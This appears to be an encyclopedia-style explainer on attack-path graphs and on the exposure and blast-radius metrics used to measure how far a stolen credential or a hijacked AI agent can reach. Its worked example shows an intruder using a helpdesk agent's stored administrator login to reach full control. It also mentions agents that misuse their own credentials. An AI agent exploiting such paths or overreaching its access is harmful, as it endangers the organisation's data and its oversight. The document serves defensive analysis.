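# Blast-radius and exposure metrics: measuring what a compromised credential or AI agent can reach

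## Attack-path graphs and the two directions of reach

Blast-radius and exposure metrics estimate how far an intruder could get inside an organisation's computer systems after taking over one account. Security teams compute them from an attack-path graph, a record of which accounts, machines, software agents and data stores can take control of which others. A company can use the graph to work out what share of its staff accounts could lead an intruder to full control of the network, or which databases an intruder could open with one engineer's stolen password. AI agents now hold accounts and permissions too, so the same calculations apply to an agent that has been hijacked or that misbehaves on its own.

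### Principals, credentials and grants

A principal is an identity that can act in a system: a user, a service account (the account a program runs under), a machine or an AI agent. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines it similarly, as an entity that can authenticate and hold permissions. SpecterOps is the security company that develops BloodHound, the tool that made attack-path graphs common. A credential is a secret or token that lets its holder act as a principal, such as a password or the key a program presents when it connects to a database. The system treats anyone who presents the credential as the principal.

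A direct grant is access written in a principal's permission settings. A list of an account's direct grants can be accurate and still omit most of the important things the account can do, yet administrators usually start with that list when assessing an account's access.

Robbins (2018), in *Introducing the Adversary Resilience Methodology*, gives a small example from a Windows network in which an employee's account has administrator rights on one desktop machine. Also logged on to that machine is an account called AntiVirus, which belongs to Domain Admins, a group with control over the whole network. Someone who has the employee's password can use the administrator rights to extract the AntiVirus password from the desktop, then log in with it. Domain Admins does not appear anywhere in the employee's own settings. Robbins, who helped create BloodHound, relates the example to a blog post by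 John Lambert, which argues that defenders think in lists while attackers think in graphs.

The computer scientists Miller and Shapiro had drawn a similar distinction years earlier in *Paradigm Regained*. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through others. If a user with permission to read a file keeps sending copies to a colleague who lacks that permission, the colleague still has authority to read the file. From here on, "reachable authority" means everything a principal can come to control or access through such chains, beyond its direct grants.

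### The privilege graph

An older way to record permissions is the access matrix, a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the user's rights in each cell. The table can change because users pass rights on to each other. In the 1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether, given the current table and the rules for passing on rights, a particular user could ever gain a particular right. They called this the safety problem and proved that no procedure can solve it for every possible set of rules. Miller and Shapiro point out, however, that it can be solved for the rules of some real protection systems.

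Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* (1994) represents each set of privileges as a node. An edge from X to Y means that any user who can acquire X can also acquire Y. To find out whether a user can obtain a right, one looks for a path to it, which is a chain of edges followed in the direction of their arrows.

The worked example has three users, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a file that only *c* has the right to read. User *a* owns a start-up script that *b* runs, so *a* can plant code in the script and read the data files that *b* can read. User *b* can write to a file that controls who may log in as *c*, so *b* can read and write *c*'s data files. A path runs from *a* through *b*'s reading rights to *c*'s reading rights, so *a* can read the file even though the matrix cell for *a* and that file is empty.

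User a cannot change c's files, because a gains only the reading rights that b has picked up. A cruder graph, with one node for each user, would join a to b and b to c and wrongly suggest that a could change c's files. Chaining edges is sound only when the control gained at one step is enough for the next.

The graph also needs far fewer entries than the matrix. Dacier and Deswarte considered n users in a row, each with m files and each able to take over the next user's reading rights. Filling in the matrix one right at a time takes m × n × (n − 1) / 2 steps, or 4.95 million for 100 users with 1,000 files each. Recording only who can take over whose rights takes n − 1 entries, or 99 in this example, and following those entries shows which files each user can read.

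*Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, a later paper by Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche from the same laboratory, reports using such graphs to monitor a working system for more than a year. It gives a simple example of why chains surprise people. In a Unix file called .rhosts, a user can name others who may log in to the account without a password. User U1 names U2, perhaps so that U2 can deal with urgent work during a holiday, which is reasonable and safer than sharing a password. U2 then names U3 for equally good reasons. U3 can now log in as U2, and from there as U1, gaining U1's privileges even though U1 never trusted U3 and would see nothing wrong in U1's own file.

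In *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche compare the graph to a maze. Each node is a room, and each edge is a door that opens in one direction only. The doors are transparent, so an intruder can see into the adjoining rooms but has no plan of the building. Some locks are better than others. The basic attack-path graph leaves out this difference and shows only which doors exist, so an edge that takes a month of password guessing looks the same as one that takes a second.

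### What counts as an edge

In the attack-path graphs security teams now use, an edge from X to Y means that whoever controls X can gain control of, or access to, Y. Some edges come directly from permission settings, and others from how systems work. *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023) gives several examples of the second kind. Whoever controls a machine also controls any user logged on to it, because the machine holds that user's login material in memory. Whoever controls the software that hosts a virtual machine controls the virtual machine. Many security products let their operators run commands remotely on every computer they protect, so if one is installed on the server that manages everyone's passwords, its operators control that server too.

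Some attacks require two things at once, which a single arrow represents poorly. For example, a password alone does not open an account that also requires a hardware key. On Windows networks, the DCSync attack, which copies password data out of the central directory, needs two separate permissions. BloodHound adds a DCSync arrow where the required permissions occur together, which SpecterOps calls a composite edge.

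People who build these graphs must also decide whether to include edges they are unsure of, and "conservative" has been used for both choices. Miller and Shapiro use it for analysis that assumes every program is hostile and will pass on whatever it can. If that analysis finds no path, the target is reliably out of reach, but a path shows only that the target might be reachable, because a well-behaved program along the way might not cooperate. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, which describes an extension of BloodHound to Microsoft's AI agents, uses the word for leaving out any relationship that the software can't yet confirm. This keeps false alarms down, but a target may be reachable even when the graph shows no path to it, because an edge may be missing.

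### Tier zero

Most of the metrics need a target, usually tier zero, the assets whose control gives control of the whole environment. On a Windows network, these include the domain controllers, the servers that hold the central directory of accounts. For organisations on the code-hosting service GitHub, SpecterOps puts organisation administration in tier zero because administrators decide who gets access to everything else.

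It is harder to settle exactly what belongs in the category. Microsoft's original wording covered anything with "direct or indirect" administrative control of the directory, and Knudsen and colleagues fairly object that it defines neither adjective. They instead define the category as the assets that control an enterprise's identities, plus those assets' security dependencies. They include the Backup Operators group, whose members can copy any file off a domain controller and so extract the credentials needed to take over the network. They exclude a group whose members can write new policy settings but can't apply them to anything.

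If tier zero includes whatever controls tier zero, and control passes along chains, then every account with a path to tier zero belongs to it, and no outside accounts with a path remain to be counted. BloodHound's commercial edition avoids this by limiting what tier zero includes. According to SpecterOps, it starts with a fixed list of assets plus any that the customer adds, then includes the members of the groups and roles on that list and the containers and policies that govern them. Any control over those assets from outside this boundary counts as an attack path. Two organisations with identical permissions can therefore have different exposure figures because they set the boundary differently.

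### Backward from a target, forward from a credential

A defender can trace an attack-path graph in two directions. Tracing the arrows backward from a target shows which principals can reach it. Exposure is the share of principals that have at least one path to the target. The defender can also start from a credential and trace forward to find everything its holder can reach. That set, or a number that summarises it, is the blast radius.

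*Microsoft Security Exposure Management Graph* (BarHadad, 2024) defines blast radius as the routes that originate from an entity and asset exposure as the routes that lead to one. The sample queries in *Uncover hidden security risks with Microsoft Sentinel graph* (ManojRaheja, 2025) include "What is the blast radius from 'Laura Hanak'?" and a question about who can get to a particular key vault, which is a store for passwords and encryption keys. Vendors' terms and measures vary. SpecterOps calls blast radius "impact", and BarHadad's exposure score is a count of starting points, while SpecterOps also gives a percentage.

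R(x) is the set of nodes that x can reach, and A(t) is the set of principals that can reach t. A principal x is in A(t) exactly when t is in R(x). In a full table of who can reach what, with a row for each starting point and a column for each target, row x gives R(x) and column t gives A(t).

Exposure and blast radius use the same access data but inform different decisions. A defender protecting one database reads its column to find access to cut, while a defender responding to a leaked password reads that account's row to see what to check first. Neither measure can replace the other, because an account can open a dozen sensitive databases, and so have a wide blast radius, without adding to the exposure of tier zero.

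A standard graph search is enough to answer both questions. The forward search marks the starting node, follows every edge that leaves it, and marks the nodes at the other ends. It repeats this from each newly marked node and stops when no new ones turn up. The backward search does the same from the target, following the edges in reverse. Because each search handles each node and edge once, its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

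One backward search from tier zero finds every principal with a path to it. Computing the blast radius of every credential takes more work because the simple method requires a separate search from each starting point. This is still feasible on a real network. Robbins charted how many other machines an intruder could compromise from each of more than 12,000 computers in a sample database.

### The example graph

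The calculations in later sections all use one small graph of an invented company with eight principals. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan are employees, and Mara is an administrator. H is an AI agent that answers helpdesk requests, C is an AI agent that writes code, and D is a deploy account, the service account that installs new versions of the company's software. The only tier-zero node is T, the organisation administrator role. The graph has three sensitive resources, which are payroll, the customer database and the source repository, where the company keeps its code. It also has one resource that isn't sensitive, the wiki.

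| From | To | Why the edge exists |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | H | Alice may send requests to the helpdesk agent |
| Bob | H | Bob may send requests to the helpdesk agent |
| Carol | C | Carol gives the coding agent its tasks |
| Dan | wiki | Dan can read and edit the wiki |
| H | Mara | H acts through a connection that stores Mara's login |
| Mara | payroll | Mara administers the payroll system |
| Mara | D | Mara manages the deploy account and can reset its credential |
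| C | repository | C can write code to the repository |
| repository | D | The deployment pipeline runs repository code as D |
| D | customer database | D updates the database and holds a key to it |
| D | T | D can assume the administrator role |

Role T controls everything, so it has an edge to every other node. The table omits those edges for readability, but anything that reaches T can reach every other node. Because D can assume T, a strict reading of the definitions above would put D in tier zero too. Here, tier zero contains only T to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

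Two of the edges have close counterparts in real products. The edge from H to Mara resembles a feature of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. An agent's maker can connect it to another service with a personal login, and Microsoft warns that the agent then uses the maker's credentials no matter who is using it. The edge from the repository to D reflects how automated pipelines store their keys. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. If D's key is one of those secrets, anyone with write access to the repository can act as D.

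Suppose someone steals Alice's password. Her only direct grant is permission to use the helpdesk agent, H. The thief logs in as Alice and asks H to reset the credential of the deploy account, D. H does this through the stored connection, under Mara's identity. The thief then logs in as D and assumes role T, gaining control of the company's whole environment. The full path is Alice → H → Mara → D → T.

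Each setting along the path is defensible, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could approve them all. Staff need the helpdesk agent, the agent needs a login, Mara's job includes maintaining the deploy account, and that account has to make changes that only an administrator may make. Shamir describes the same pattern in Microsoft's products, where an employee is allowed to invoke an agent, the agent uses its maker's login, and the maker has good reason to have access to sensitive resources.

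The edge from H to Mara assumes that Alice can get H to do anything Mara could do. This is a strong assumption, because a real connection might cover only one of the many services Mara uses, and a real agent might refuse the request. The graph leaves out both possibilities and treats H as fully controllable by anyone with access to it, which is the hostile-program assumption that Miller and Shapiro describe, applied to an AI agent.

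## Exposure: the share of principals that can reach tier zero

In the example company, an intruder with Alice's password can end up as organisation administrator. Exposure measures how many of the company's other accounts would have served just as well. With A(t) again standing for the set of principals that have at least one path to a target t, the formula is:

exposure(t) = 100 × (number of principals in A(t)) / (number of all principals)

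In the example the target is the role T, and a backward search from T finds A(T). The table lists one edge into T, from the deploy account D, so the search marks D. Mara and the source repository have edges to D, so the search marks both. It then marks the helpdesk agent H, which has an edge to Mara, and the coding agent C, which has an edge to the repository. Next it marks Alice and Bob, who have edges to H, and Carol, who has an edge to C. The only edges into those three people come from T, which has an edge to everything, so the search finds nothing new and stops.

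Seven of the eight marked nodes are principals, and the other is the repository. There are eight principals in total, so exposure is 87.5%. Dan is the only principal that can't reach tier zero, because Dan's only edge leads to the wiki, which has no outgoing edges.

### From two queries to a dashboard

The percentage came into use through BloodHound, which keeps its graph in a database that defenders can query. In February 2018 Robbins published two short queries for them to paste in. One returns the percentage of user accounts in a domain (a group of accounts and machines in a Windows network) that have a path to the Domain Admins group. The other does the same for computers. A third query returns the average path length.

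The user query counts members of Domain Admins as exposed users, because it accepts any path of one edge or more and they are one edge away from the group. The figure therefore can never fall to zero in a domain that has an administrator.

Robbins wanted to use the percentages to test repairs before anyone made them. In the sample network, members of Domain Admins had logged on to 117 machines, and an intruder on any of those could steal an administrator's login. The proposed repair was to let domain administrators log on only to domain controllers, with the prediction that no more than 5% of users and 5% of computers would then have a path to an administrator. Robbins deleted the login edges that the new rule would forbid and measured the graph again. This removed fewer paths than hoped because 15 security groups held administrator rights on the domain controllers. Deleting those groups'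 unnecessary rights removed thousands more paths, but the sample network still fell slightly short of the target.

Robbins doesn't derive the 5% figure. It makes most sense as a budget for close monitoring and manual searches for intruders, which cost too much to run across a whole company but which a security team can afford on the few machines that still have a path to tier zero.

SpecterOps later built the percentage into BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial edition of BloodHound, and changed which principals it counts. According to *Graph view*, a page of the product's documentation, exposure includes only principals outside the privilege zone under study. A privilege zone is a group of assets at one level of privilege, with tier zero at the top. Administrators inside tier zero therefore no longer count as exposed to it, so a company's exposure can fall to 0%. Robbins calculated separate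 figures for users and computers. SpecterOps now also counts virtual machines and the identities that programs use in Microsoft's cloud.

SpecterOps once defined the exposure percentage by paths to tier zero alone, but its current definition covers paths to any privileged asset. Old and new figures may therefore not be comparable, because they may refer to different targets.

### Riley's server

BloodHound Enterprise calculates exposure for tier zero as a whole and for each "finding", a specific attack path that the software has flagged for repair. In *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, Kohler (2022), the chief product officer of SpecterOps, argues for the per-finding figure using an invented helpdesk worker named Riley.

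Riley set up a server, and the system recorded Riley as the owner. Later someone promoted the server to a domain controller, but nobody changed the ownership. Riley, a helpdesk worker, now controls one of the most sensitive machines in the company. A reviewer who found this would probably want to fix it but wouldn't worry much, since it involves only one user and one machine.

The rest of the helpdesk and the system administrators can reset Riley's password, though, so any of them, or anyone who has broken into one of their accounts, can log in as Riley. Yesterday, Riley also installed new software on every workstation in the company, using a script that logged on to each one as Riley. Anyone who controls one of those workstations can extract Riley's login from its memory and use it to take over the domain controller. As a result, the stray ownership right now gives most of the organisation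 a path to full control.

Kohler argues that a fixed severity rating for the finding "user owns a domain controller" would miss all this, because the danger lies in the edges that lead to Riley. Counting the principals that can reach Riley takes those edges into account. In one company, one finding might give 93% of users a path to tier zero, while other findings give 41% or 10%.

The example also shows how quickly exposure can change. The day before the installation, only the helpdesk and the system administrators could reach tier zero through the finding. No permissions changed overnight, but the script left logins behind, and each one added an edge to the graph.

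According to SpecterOps' *Posture page*, the product rates an attack path's severity as critical if at least 95% of users and computers can abuse it, high at 80% to 94%, moderate at 40% to 79%, and low below that. The product's dashboard also plots the total exposure of tier zero over time. Unlike Robbins's queries, that total includes principals from connected environments, such as another domain that the company's domain trusts.

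### Impact, and findings that have no exposure

SpecterOps calls blast radius "impact" and reports it both as the number of principals an intruder could compromise from the finding through the attack path and as the percentage of the environment affected. If the finding is the edge from D to T in the example graph, seven principals, including D, can reach it, so its exposure is 87.5%. The edge leads to T, which controls everything, so by this definition an intruder could compromise all eight principals.

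Impact will be near its maximum for almost any path into tier zero, since tier zero is defined by control of everything. Impact separates findings better in lower zones, but counting only principals misses access to data. Mara's edge to payroll leads to the whole company's salaries but to no further principal, so its impact count would be zero.

Some findings have an impact but no exposure. SpecterOps distinguishes relationship-based findings, which run from a source principal to a target, from list-based findings, which concern a flaw in one principal's configuration. A setting that makes an account's password easy to crack would be list-based. Exposure is the number of principals that can reach a finding's source, so list-based findings, which have no source, have no exposure.

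This is consistent, but it can mislead someone who sorts findings by exposure. Perhaps everyone on the network could try to crack that password. The figure is missing because of how the graph records the flaw, not because of how many people could exploit it.

### Google's attack exposure score

Google Cloud uses nearly the same name for a different calculation. Its *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* describes a system that simulates attacks on a customer's cloud environment roughly every six hours. Each attack begins on the public internet and tries known methods to reach the resources that the customer has marked as valuable. The customer assigns each of these resources a high, medium or low priority, worth 10, 5 or 1 points. In outline, a resource's score is its priority points multiplied by the share of simulated attacks that succeed.

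Suppose 40% of the attacks reach a high-priority database. Its score is 0.4 × 10 = 4, out of a maximum of 10. For a finding, such as a badly configured firewall, the system also multiplies by the number of valuable resources the finding exposes. If it exposes three, the score is about 12. Scores for findings have no upper limit.

BloodHound calculates exposure for an intruder who already has an account, by counting the accounts that would be enough to reach tier zero. Google's score also includes the work of getting in. Its formula doesn't include the total number of principals, so idle accounts cannot dilute it. However, Google Cloud warns that a score of zero doesn't mean zero risk, because the simulations exclude malicious or careless insiders, undiscovered flaws, and other companies' infrastructure. An AI agent that misuses its own credential is an insider in this sense, so a database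 could score zero while the company's own agent has full access to it.

### Changes that leave every path in place

The exposure percentage can fall because fewer principals can reach tier zero or because the total number of principals grew. Only the first can mean that the company has closed a path, and it doesn't always. The table shows the effect of several changes, each made separately to the original example graph. Following SpecterOps, it leaves out principals inside tier zero.

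| Change to the example graph | Principals with a path | Principals counted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Remove Mara's login from the helpdesk agent | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Add eight AI agents with no access to anything | 7 | 16 | 43.75% |
| Add eight AI agents that can write to the repository | 15 | 16 | 93.75% |
| Delete Dan's account | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Put D in tier zero | 6 | 7 | 85.7% |
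| Put every principal that has a path in tier zero | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Put the wiki in tier zero | 8 | 8 | 100% |

Removing Mara's login from the helpdesk agent cuts off Alice, Bob and the agent itself from tier zero, and lowers exposure to 50%. Adding eight idle agents instead lowers it to 43.75% without cutting off anyone. A manager who saw only the two percentages would wrongly conclude that adding the idle agents did more for security. Deleting Dan's account, which is sensible if Dan has left the company, raises exposure.

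If k of n principals have a path to tier zero and the company adds m more, of which a share q have a path, exposure becomes 100 × (k + qm) / (n + m). As m grows, exposure approaches 100 × q, regardless of how many of the original principals have a path. In a company that creates large numbers of agents, exposure therefore increasingly reflects the share of agents that have a path.

SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) cites industry estimates of about 20 non-human identities for every human one, with many organisations heading for 40 as each new AI agent gets an identity. If a company with a fixed staff goes from 20 to 40, the total per employee, including the employee's own identity, rises from 21 to 41. If none of the new identities has a path to tier zero, exposure falls to 21/41 of its old value. A figure of 70% would drop to about 36% with every original path still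 open.

That is an extreme case, because people create agents to give them access to things. An agent that runs on its maker's login, like those Shamir describes, has every path its maker has. Adding a batch of these agents can raise exposure, as in the table's fourth row, and that rise reflects new paths to tier zero. But when exposure falls, the percentage alone doesn't show whether staff accounts are getting safer or the company is just adding harmless bots.

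Reporting a separate figure for each type of principal helps a good deal. In the example, four of the five people (80%) and both AI agents (100%) have a path. Adding the eight idle agents lowers the figure for agents to 20% but leaves the figure for people at 80%. Robbins's queries had this protection from the start because they counted users and computers separately. The raw count also helps, since it stays at seven when the idle agents are added.

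The boundary of tier zero matters just as much. Including D, as a strict definition would, barely changes the result. Adding Mara as well, because Mara controls D, gives five principals out of six, or 83.3%. Repeating this step eventually puts all seven principals other than Dan in tier zero. Only Dan is then counted, and because Dan has no path, exposure is zero, a perfect score even though nearly everyone in the company is effectively an administrator.

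Widening the tier-zero boundary can also raise exposure. If the company decided that the wiki was critical, perhaps because somebody keeps recovery passwords there, Dan would have a path too and exposure would be 100%. Taking the wiki off the list would bring exposure back to 87.5%, even if the passwords were still there.

Exposure is therefore a poor target unless it comes with conditions. To meet Robbins's 5% as a figure for all principals together, the example company could repair its deployment pipeline and its helpdesk agent, or it could create 132 idle accounts, since 7 out of 140 is 5%. Adding just ten would change the severity label on the edge from D to T from high to low (7 out of 18 is 38.9%). Adding idle accounts would not lower Google's score, but relabelling assets would. Changing the database in the earlier example from high to low priority cuts its score from 4 to 0.4, and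 setting its value to "none" removes it from the valuable set altogether. These changes can happen without any dishonesty, because departments create accounts and reclassify assets all the time for their own reasons.

### One edge away or ten

Every principal with a path to tier zero adds the same amount to exposure, however long the path is. In the example, D is one edge from the administrator role, Mara is two edges away, the two agents are three, and Alice, Bob and Carol are four. A thief with D's key needs only one step to reach the role, while a thief with Alice's password needs four, and somebody might notice any of them.

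This bluntness is sometimes useful. In Robbins's sample network, nearly all the shortest paths to Domain Admins ran through one account, USER99, so a picture of those paths made the account look far more important than it was. When Robbins deleted it from the graph and recalculated, every user who had a path before still had one, and it was just one step longer. The number of exposed users hardly changed, which correctly showed that the deletion had done little to reduce exposure.

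But the same property hides partial progress. Suppose Alice could also give tasks to the coding agent. If the company removes Mara's login from the helpdesk agent, Alice still counts as exposed because the route through the repository remains. She stops counting only when the last route is closed. On a densely connected network, a team could do months of worthwhile work with almost no change in the figure, then see it fall sharply after one final fix.

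### Published averages

SpecterOps' two-page datasheet *BloodHound Enterprise* reports that, on average, over 70% of users in a Windows domain have at least one path to tier zero. The figure comes from a vendor marketing the product that measures it. It may well be right, since Robbins's account of the sample network and Kohler's of Riley both show how easily a few carelessly created edges can expose most of an organisation. But the datasheet gives no sample size, date or method, so nobody outside the company can check the figure or compare their own result with it.

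To do that, a reader would need to know how many domains went into the average and whether SpecterOps measured them before or after their owners began repairs. Companies that buy such a tool may also have worse networks than most, or just more worried security teams. The method of averaging matters too. If one domain has 100 users, all exposed, and another has 10,000 users, 40% of them exposed, the average of the two percentages is 70%. Pooling the users gives 4,100 out of 10,100, or 40.6%. The reader would also need to know what counted as tier zero in each domain and which account types the denominator included.

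The same caution applies to the improvement that SpecterOps reports. According to its 2025 report, customers often reduce tier-zero exposure by "over 30%" in their first 30 days, and one customer eliminated every path to tier zero. A 30% reduction from 80% would leave exposure at 50% if SpecterOps subtracts percentage points, or 56% if it takes 30% of the original figure. The report doesn't specify which method it uses or how many customers achieved the reduction.

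The *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that attack graphs collected from organisations showed about 80% exposure in 16% of them. This figure and SpecterOps's average above 70% can both be correct, but if the 16% are the organisations at 80% or higher, the other 84% would need to average at least 64% for the overall average to reach 70%. More likely, the two figures measure somewhat different things, since SpecterOps describes users in a domain and Verizon describes whole organisations.

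Exposure is the probability that a principal picked at random, with every principal equally likely, has a path to tier zero. The *2026 DBIR* interprets 80% exposure as an 80% or better chance that an intruder with a low-level account will compromise a key administrator or system. This overstates what exposure measures, because it requires assuming that intruders pick their starting accounts uniformly at random and complete every path they start.

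Exposure counts every principal equally, but real intruders start from some more often than others. The example company's exposure is 87.5%. If half of all break-ins there began with Dan's account, because Dan reuses passwords, and the rest were spread evenly over the other principals, an intruder would have a path to tier zero 50% of the time. If every break-in began with the helpdesk agent, because it reads messages from strangers, the figure would be 100%. Adding eight idle agents that can't reach tier zero, and that no intruder starts from, would halve exposure without changing an intruder's chance of having a path.

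### Tracking one company over time

People who defend the metric have a good answer to much of this. Kohler presents tier-zero exposure as something an organisation measures repeatedly on its own network, so that the security team and the directory administrators share one figure and can see whether a repair worked. Because the metric wasn't designed for ranking companies against each other, oddities in the boundary or the denominator matter less if they stay the same from month to month.

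The defence is strongest for Robbins's original procedure, in which the analyst deletes edges from a copy of the graph and measures exposure again. The principals and the target stay the same, so any fall in exposure comes from the deleted edges. The defence is also fairly strong over short periods. If a company's exposure jumps from 20% to 90% overnight, somebody has almost certainly created a dangerous edge. Kohler points out that finding it the next day is much better than finding it a year later, when business processes have come to depend on it.

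Over a year, though, the environment itself changes. The company hires people and creates agents, and it may buy another firm and connect the two networks, which could add thousands of principals to the total. The software changes too. BloodHound began in 2016 with three types of node and a few types of edge, and by 2025 SpecterOps counted over 30 types of node and more than 130 types of edge. When an update adds detection of a new kind of attack, measured exposure can rise even if the network hasn't changed.

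Missing data tends to lower the exposure figure. The software can only draw an edge for a login it has recorded, so a scan that misses half the workstations will usually produce a lower result. SpecterOps warns that incomplete collection significantly affects accuracy, and its dashboard plots the share of active computers that were scanned. The dashboard also plots the number of objects in tier zero, which would show if somebody moved the boundary. A company can also set the product to require a person's approval before a new object joins a zone.

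The dashboard doesn't graph the number of principals, which an influx of agents would change. A company can correct for this by saving the names of all its principals in January and recalculating exposure for those same principals in June, using the January boundary. In the example, the original eight would still be at 87.5% after the idle agents arrived, and would drop to 50% only when the company took Mara's login away from the helpdesk agent. The company would track the new agents separately, starting at 0 out of 8, and would find out quickly if somebody gave one of them a path to tier zero.

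## Blast radius: what one credential can reach

When a company learns that someone has stolen Alice's password, it needs to know what the thief can reach. A forward search from Alice marks the helpdesk agent H, then Mara, then payroll and the deploy account D, and finally the customer database and the administrator role T. These nodes make up R(Alice), the blast radius of Alice's credential. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation for AI agents, describes earlier graph-based work that uses the same idea, defining impact scope as all the resource nodes a subject can access in a permission graph.

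The people handling the theft can work directly from this set. To compare credentials or track one over time, the company has to reduce the set to a number, and several quite different numbers are called "blast radius."

### Counts and weighted shares

The simplest number is a count of the nodes reached. Counting only sensitive resources leaves out clutter such as the wiki. A value-weighted share goes further and lets some resources matter more than others:

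value share(x) = 100 × (total value of the sensitive resources in R(x)) / (total value of all sensitive resources)

Suppose the example company values payroll at 10, the customer database at 10 and the source repository at 5, for a total of 25. In the table, the search stops at tier zero, so it marks T but doesn't follow the edges that leave it. The node counts exclude the starting node.

| Starting credential | Nodes reached | Sensitive resources reached | Value | Share |
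|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice or Bob | 6 | payroll, customer database | 20 | 80% |
| H (helpdesk agent) | 5 | payroll, customer database | 20 | 80% |
| Mara | 4 | payroll, customer database | 20 | 80% |
| Carol | 5 | repository, customer database | 15 | 60% |
| C (coding agent) | 4 | repository, customer database | 15 | 60% |
| D (deploy account) | 2 | customer database | 10 | 40% |
| Dan | 1 | none | 0 | 0% |

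H reaches 80% of the value, but a reviewer who looked only at its permission settings would score it at zero because it has no direct grant to any sensitive resource. Node count is a poor guide here because Carol reaches more nodes than Mara but less value. Alice and Carol tie on the count of sensitive resources, with two each.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide the ranking. Alice outranks Carol only while the repository is worth less than payroll. If the company sells software and values the repository at 20, the total becomes 40, Carol's share rises to 75% and Alice's falls to 50%. The share also depends on things the credential can't reach. With the original weights, if the company buys another database worth 25 and gives Alice no path to it, her share drops from 80% to 40%, although a thief could still take the same things. Printing the value reached beside the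 share shows that her reach hasn't changed.

### The Network Compromise Percentage

Weighted shares of this kind go back at least to Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*. Their tool, NetSPA, started from an attacker's location and worked out which computers the attacker could take over one after another. It assumed the worst, that an attacker would exploit every vulnerability within reach. The result was a figure now usually known as the Network Compromise Percentage, or NCP:

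NCP = 100 × (total value of compromised hosts) / (total value of all hosts)

System administrators supplied a value for each host (a computer or other device on the network). As a rule of thumb, Lippmann and colleagues suggested giving an ordinary desktop a value of 100 and shared equipment roughly the combined value of the machines that depend on it. A switch serving ten desktops would get 1,000, and a file server for 50 would get 5,000.

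A network of 50 desktops and that one file server has a total value of 10,000. An intruder who takes over every desktop scores 50%, and so does one who takes over only the server. Some later descriptions drop the weights. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) defines NCP as the percentage of hosts on which an attacker can get user or administrator privileges. By that definition, the first intruder scores 98% and the second scores 2%. An NCP figure therefore means little unless its publisher also gives the weights.

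Lippmann and colleagues had limited experience of how much the choice of values affected their recommendations, but they pointed out that trying different values takes little work because the values don't change the attack graph. A company could recalculate its ranking under several plausible sets of values and see which credentials stay near the top.

NetSPA used NCP to rank repairs. For each patch, it removed the edges the patch would close and recalculated the percentage, then listed the patches that lowered it most. Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, object that NCP offers little insight when one resource holds all the value. If the customer database were the example company's only valuable resource, seven principals would score 100% and Dan would score zero. If the company then made D fetch its database key from a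 locked vault, every path would gain a difficult step, but all seven scores would stay at 100%.

The objection applies to attackers with a single target, the case Idika and Bhargava study. They accept that NCP was designed for an attacker who wants to take as much as possible. But the objection also applies to a network with many valuable resources, because one tier-zero role controls all of them.

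### Saturation through tier zero

If the search continues through T, it follows T's edges to every other node. All seven principals with a path to T then reach payroll, the customer database and the repository, so each scores 100%. These scores are accurate, because an organisation administrator can reach everything, but they no longer distinguish one exposed credential from another.

They also add almost nothing to the exposure figure. Seven scores of 100% and one of zero average 87.5%, which is exactly the exposure of T. On any network where tier zero controls everything, the average can exceed exposure only by what the unexposed principals contribute.

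Stopping at T restores the ranking but introduces a different error. D gets the lowest score of the seven, 40%, even though it is one edge from the administrator role. A security team working down the table would get to D last, when it should probably be among the first.

The remedy is to report, for each credential, whether it reaches tier zero and what share of the value it reaches without going through tier zero. D's entry would be "reaches tier zero; 40% otherwise".

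If the company stops D from assuming the administrator role, nobody outside tier zero has a path to T, and tier-zero exposure falls from 87.5% to zero. A thief with Alice's password can still reach payroll and the customer database, which make up 80% of the value. A company that tracked only tier-zero exposure would see a perfect score even though someone could still get into its most sensitive records through a helpdesk request.

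The figure depends on where the company draws the tier-zero boundary. If D counts as tier zero, the search stops there and doesn't reach the customer database. Alice's share then falls to 40% and Carol's to 20%, although what each of them can do hasn't changed. As with exposure, the company needs to keep the boundary fixed when it compares months.

### Several credentials at once

Suppose a thief has the passwords of both Alice and Carol. Adding their scores gives 140%, which is impossible. The sum counts the customer database twice, because each of them can reach it. The correct method combines the two sets first and then adds up the value:

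value(R(Alice) ∪ R(Carol)) = 20 + 15 − 10 = 25

The symbol ∪ means the union, everything in at least one of the sets. The 10 subtracted is the value of the customer database. Together the two credentials reach 25 out of 25, or 100%.

A second credential adds only what the first couldn't reach. If a thief already has Alice's password, Carol's adds 20 percentage points and Bob's adds nothing. Likewise, if the company runs a hundred helpdesk agents that all use Mara's login, each scores 80% and so does the whole group. A dashboard that summed their scores would show 8,000%. The extra copies give an intruder more places to break in, which increases exposure but not how much the intruder can reach.

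BarHadad's queries can calculate a blast radius for a whole group of assets, such as everything in one project. They merge only the start and end points, because merging the nodes in between can create paths that don't exist. For example, merging H and C into a single "AI agents" node would let a path enter through H and leave through C, so Alice and Carol would both wrongly score 100%.

The union of what two credentials reach separately can also understate what they reach together. For example, an attack may need both a password and a hardware key, so that neither is enough alone. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a similar problem with actions. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents, although each permission looks reasonable alone. If the permissions are split between two agents, the documents can still leak if the agent that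 reads them can pass them to the one that sends email, and neither agent's list of reachable resources shows this risk.

Agents can affect each other just by using the same files. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, links one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads, since the second may act on what it finds there. The first agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of the second agent and any others further along the chain.

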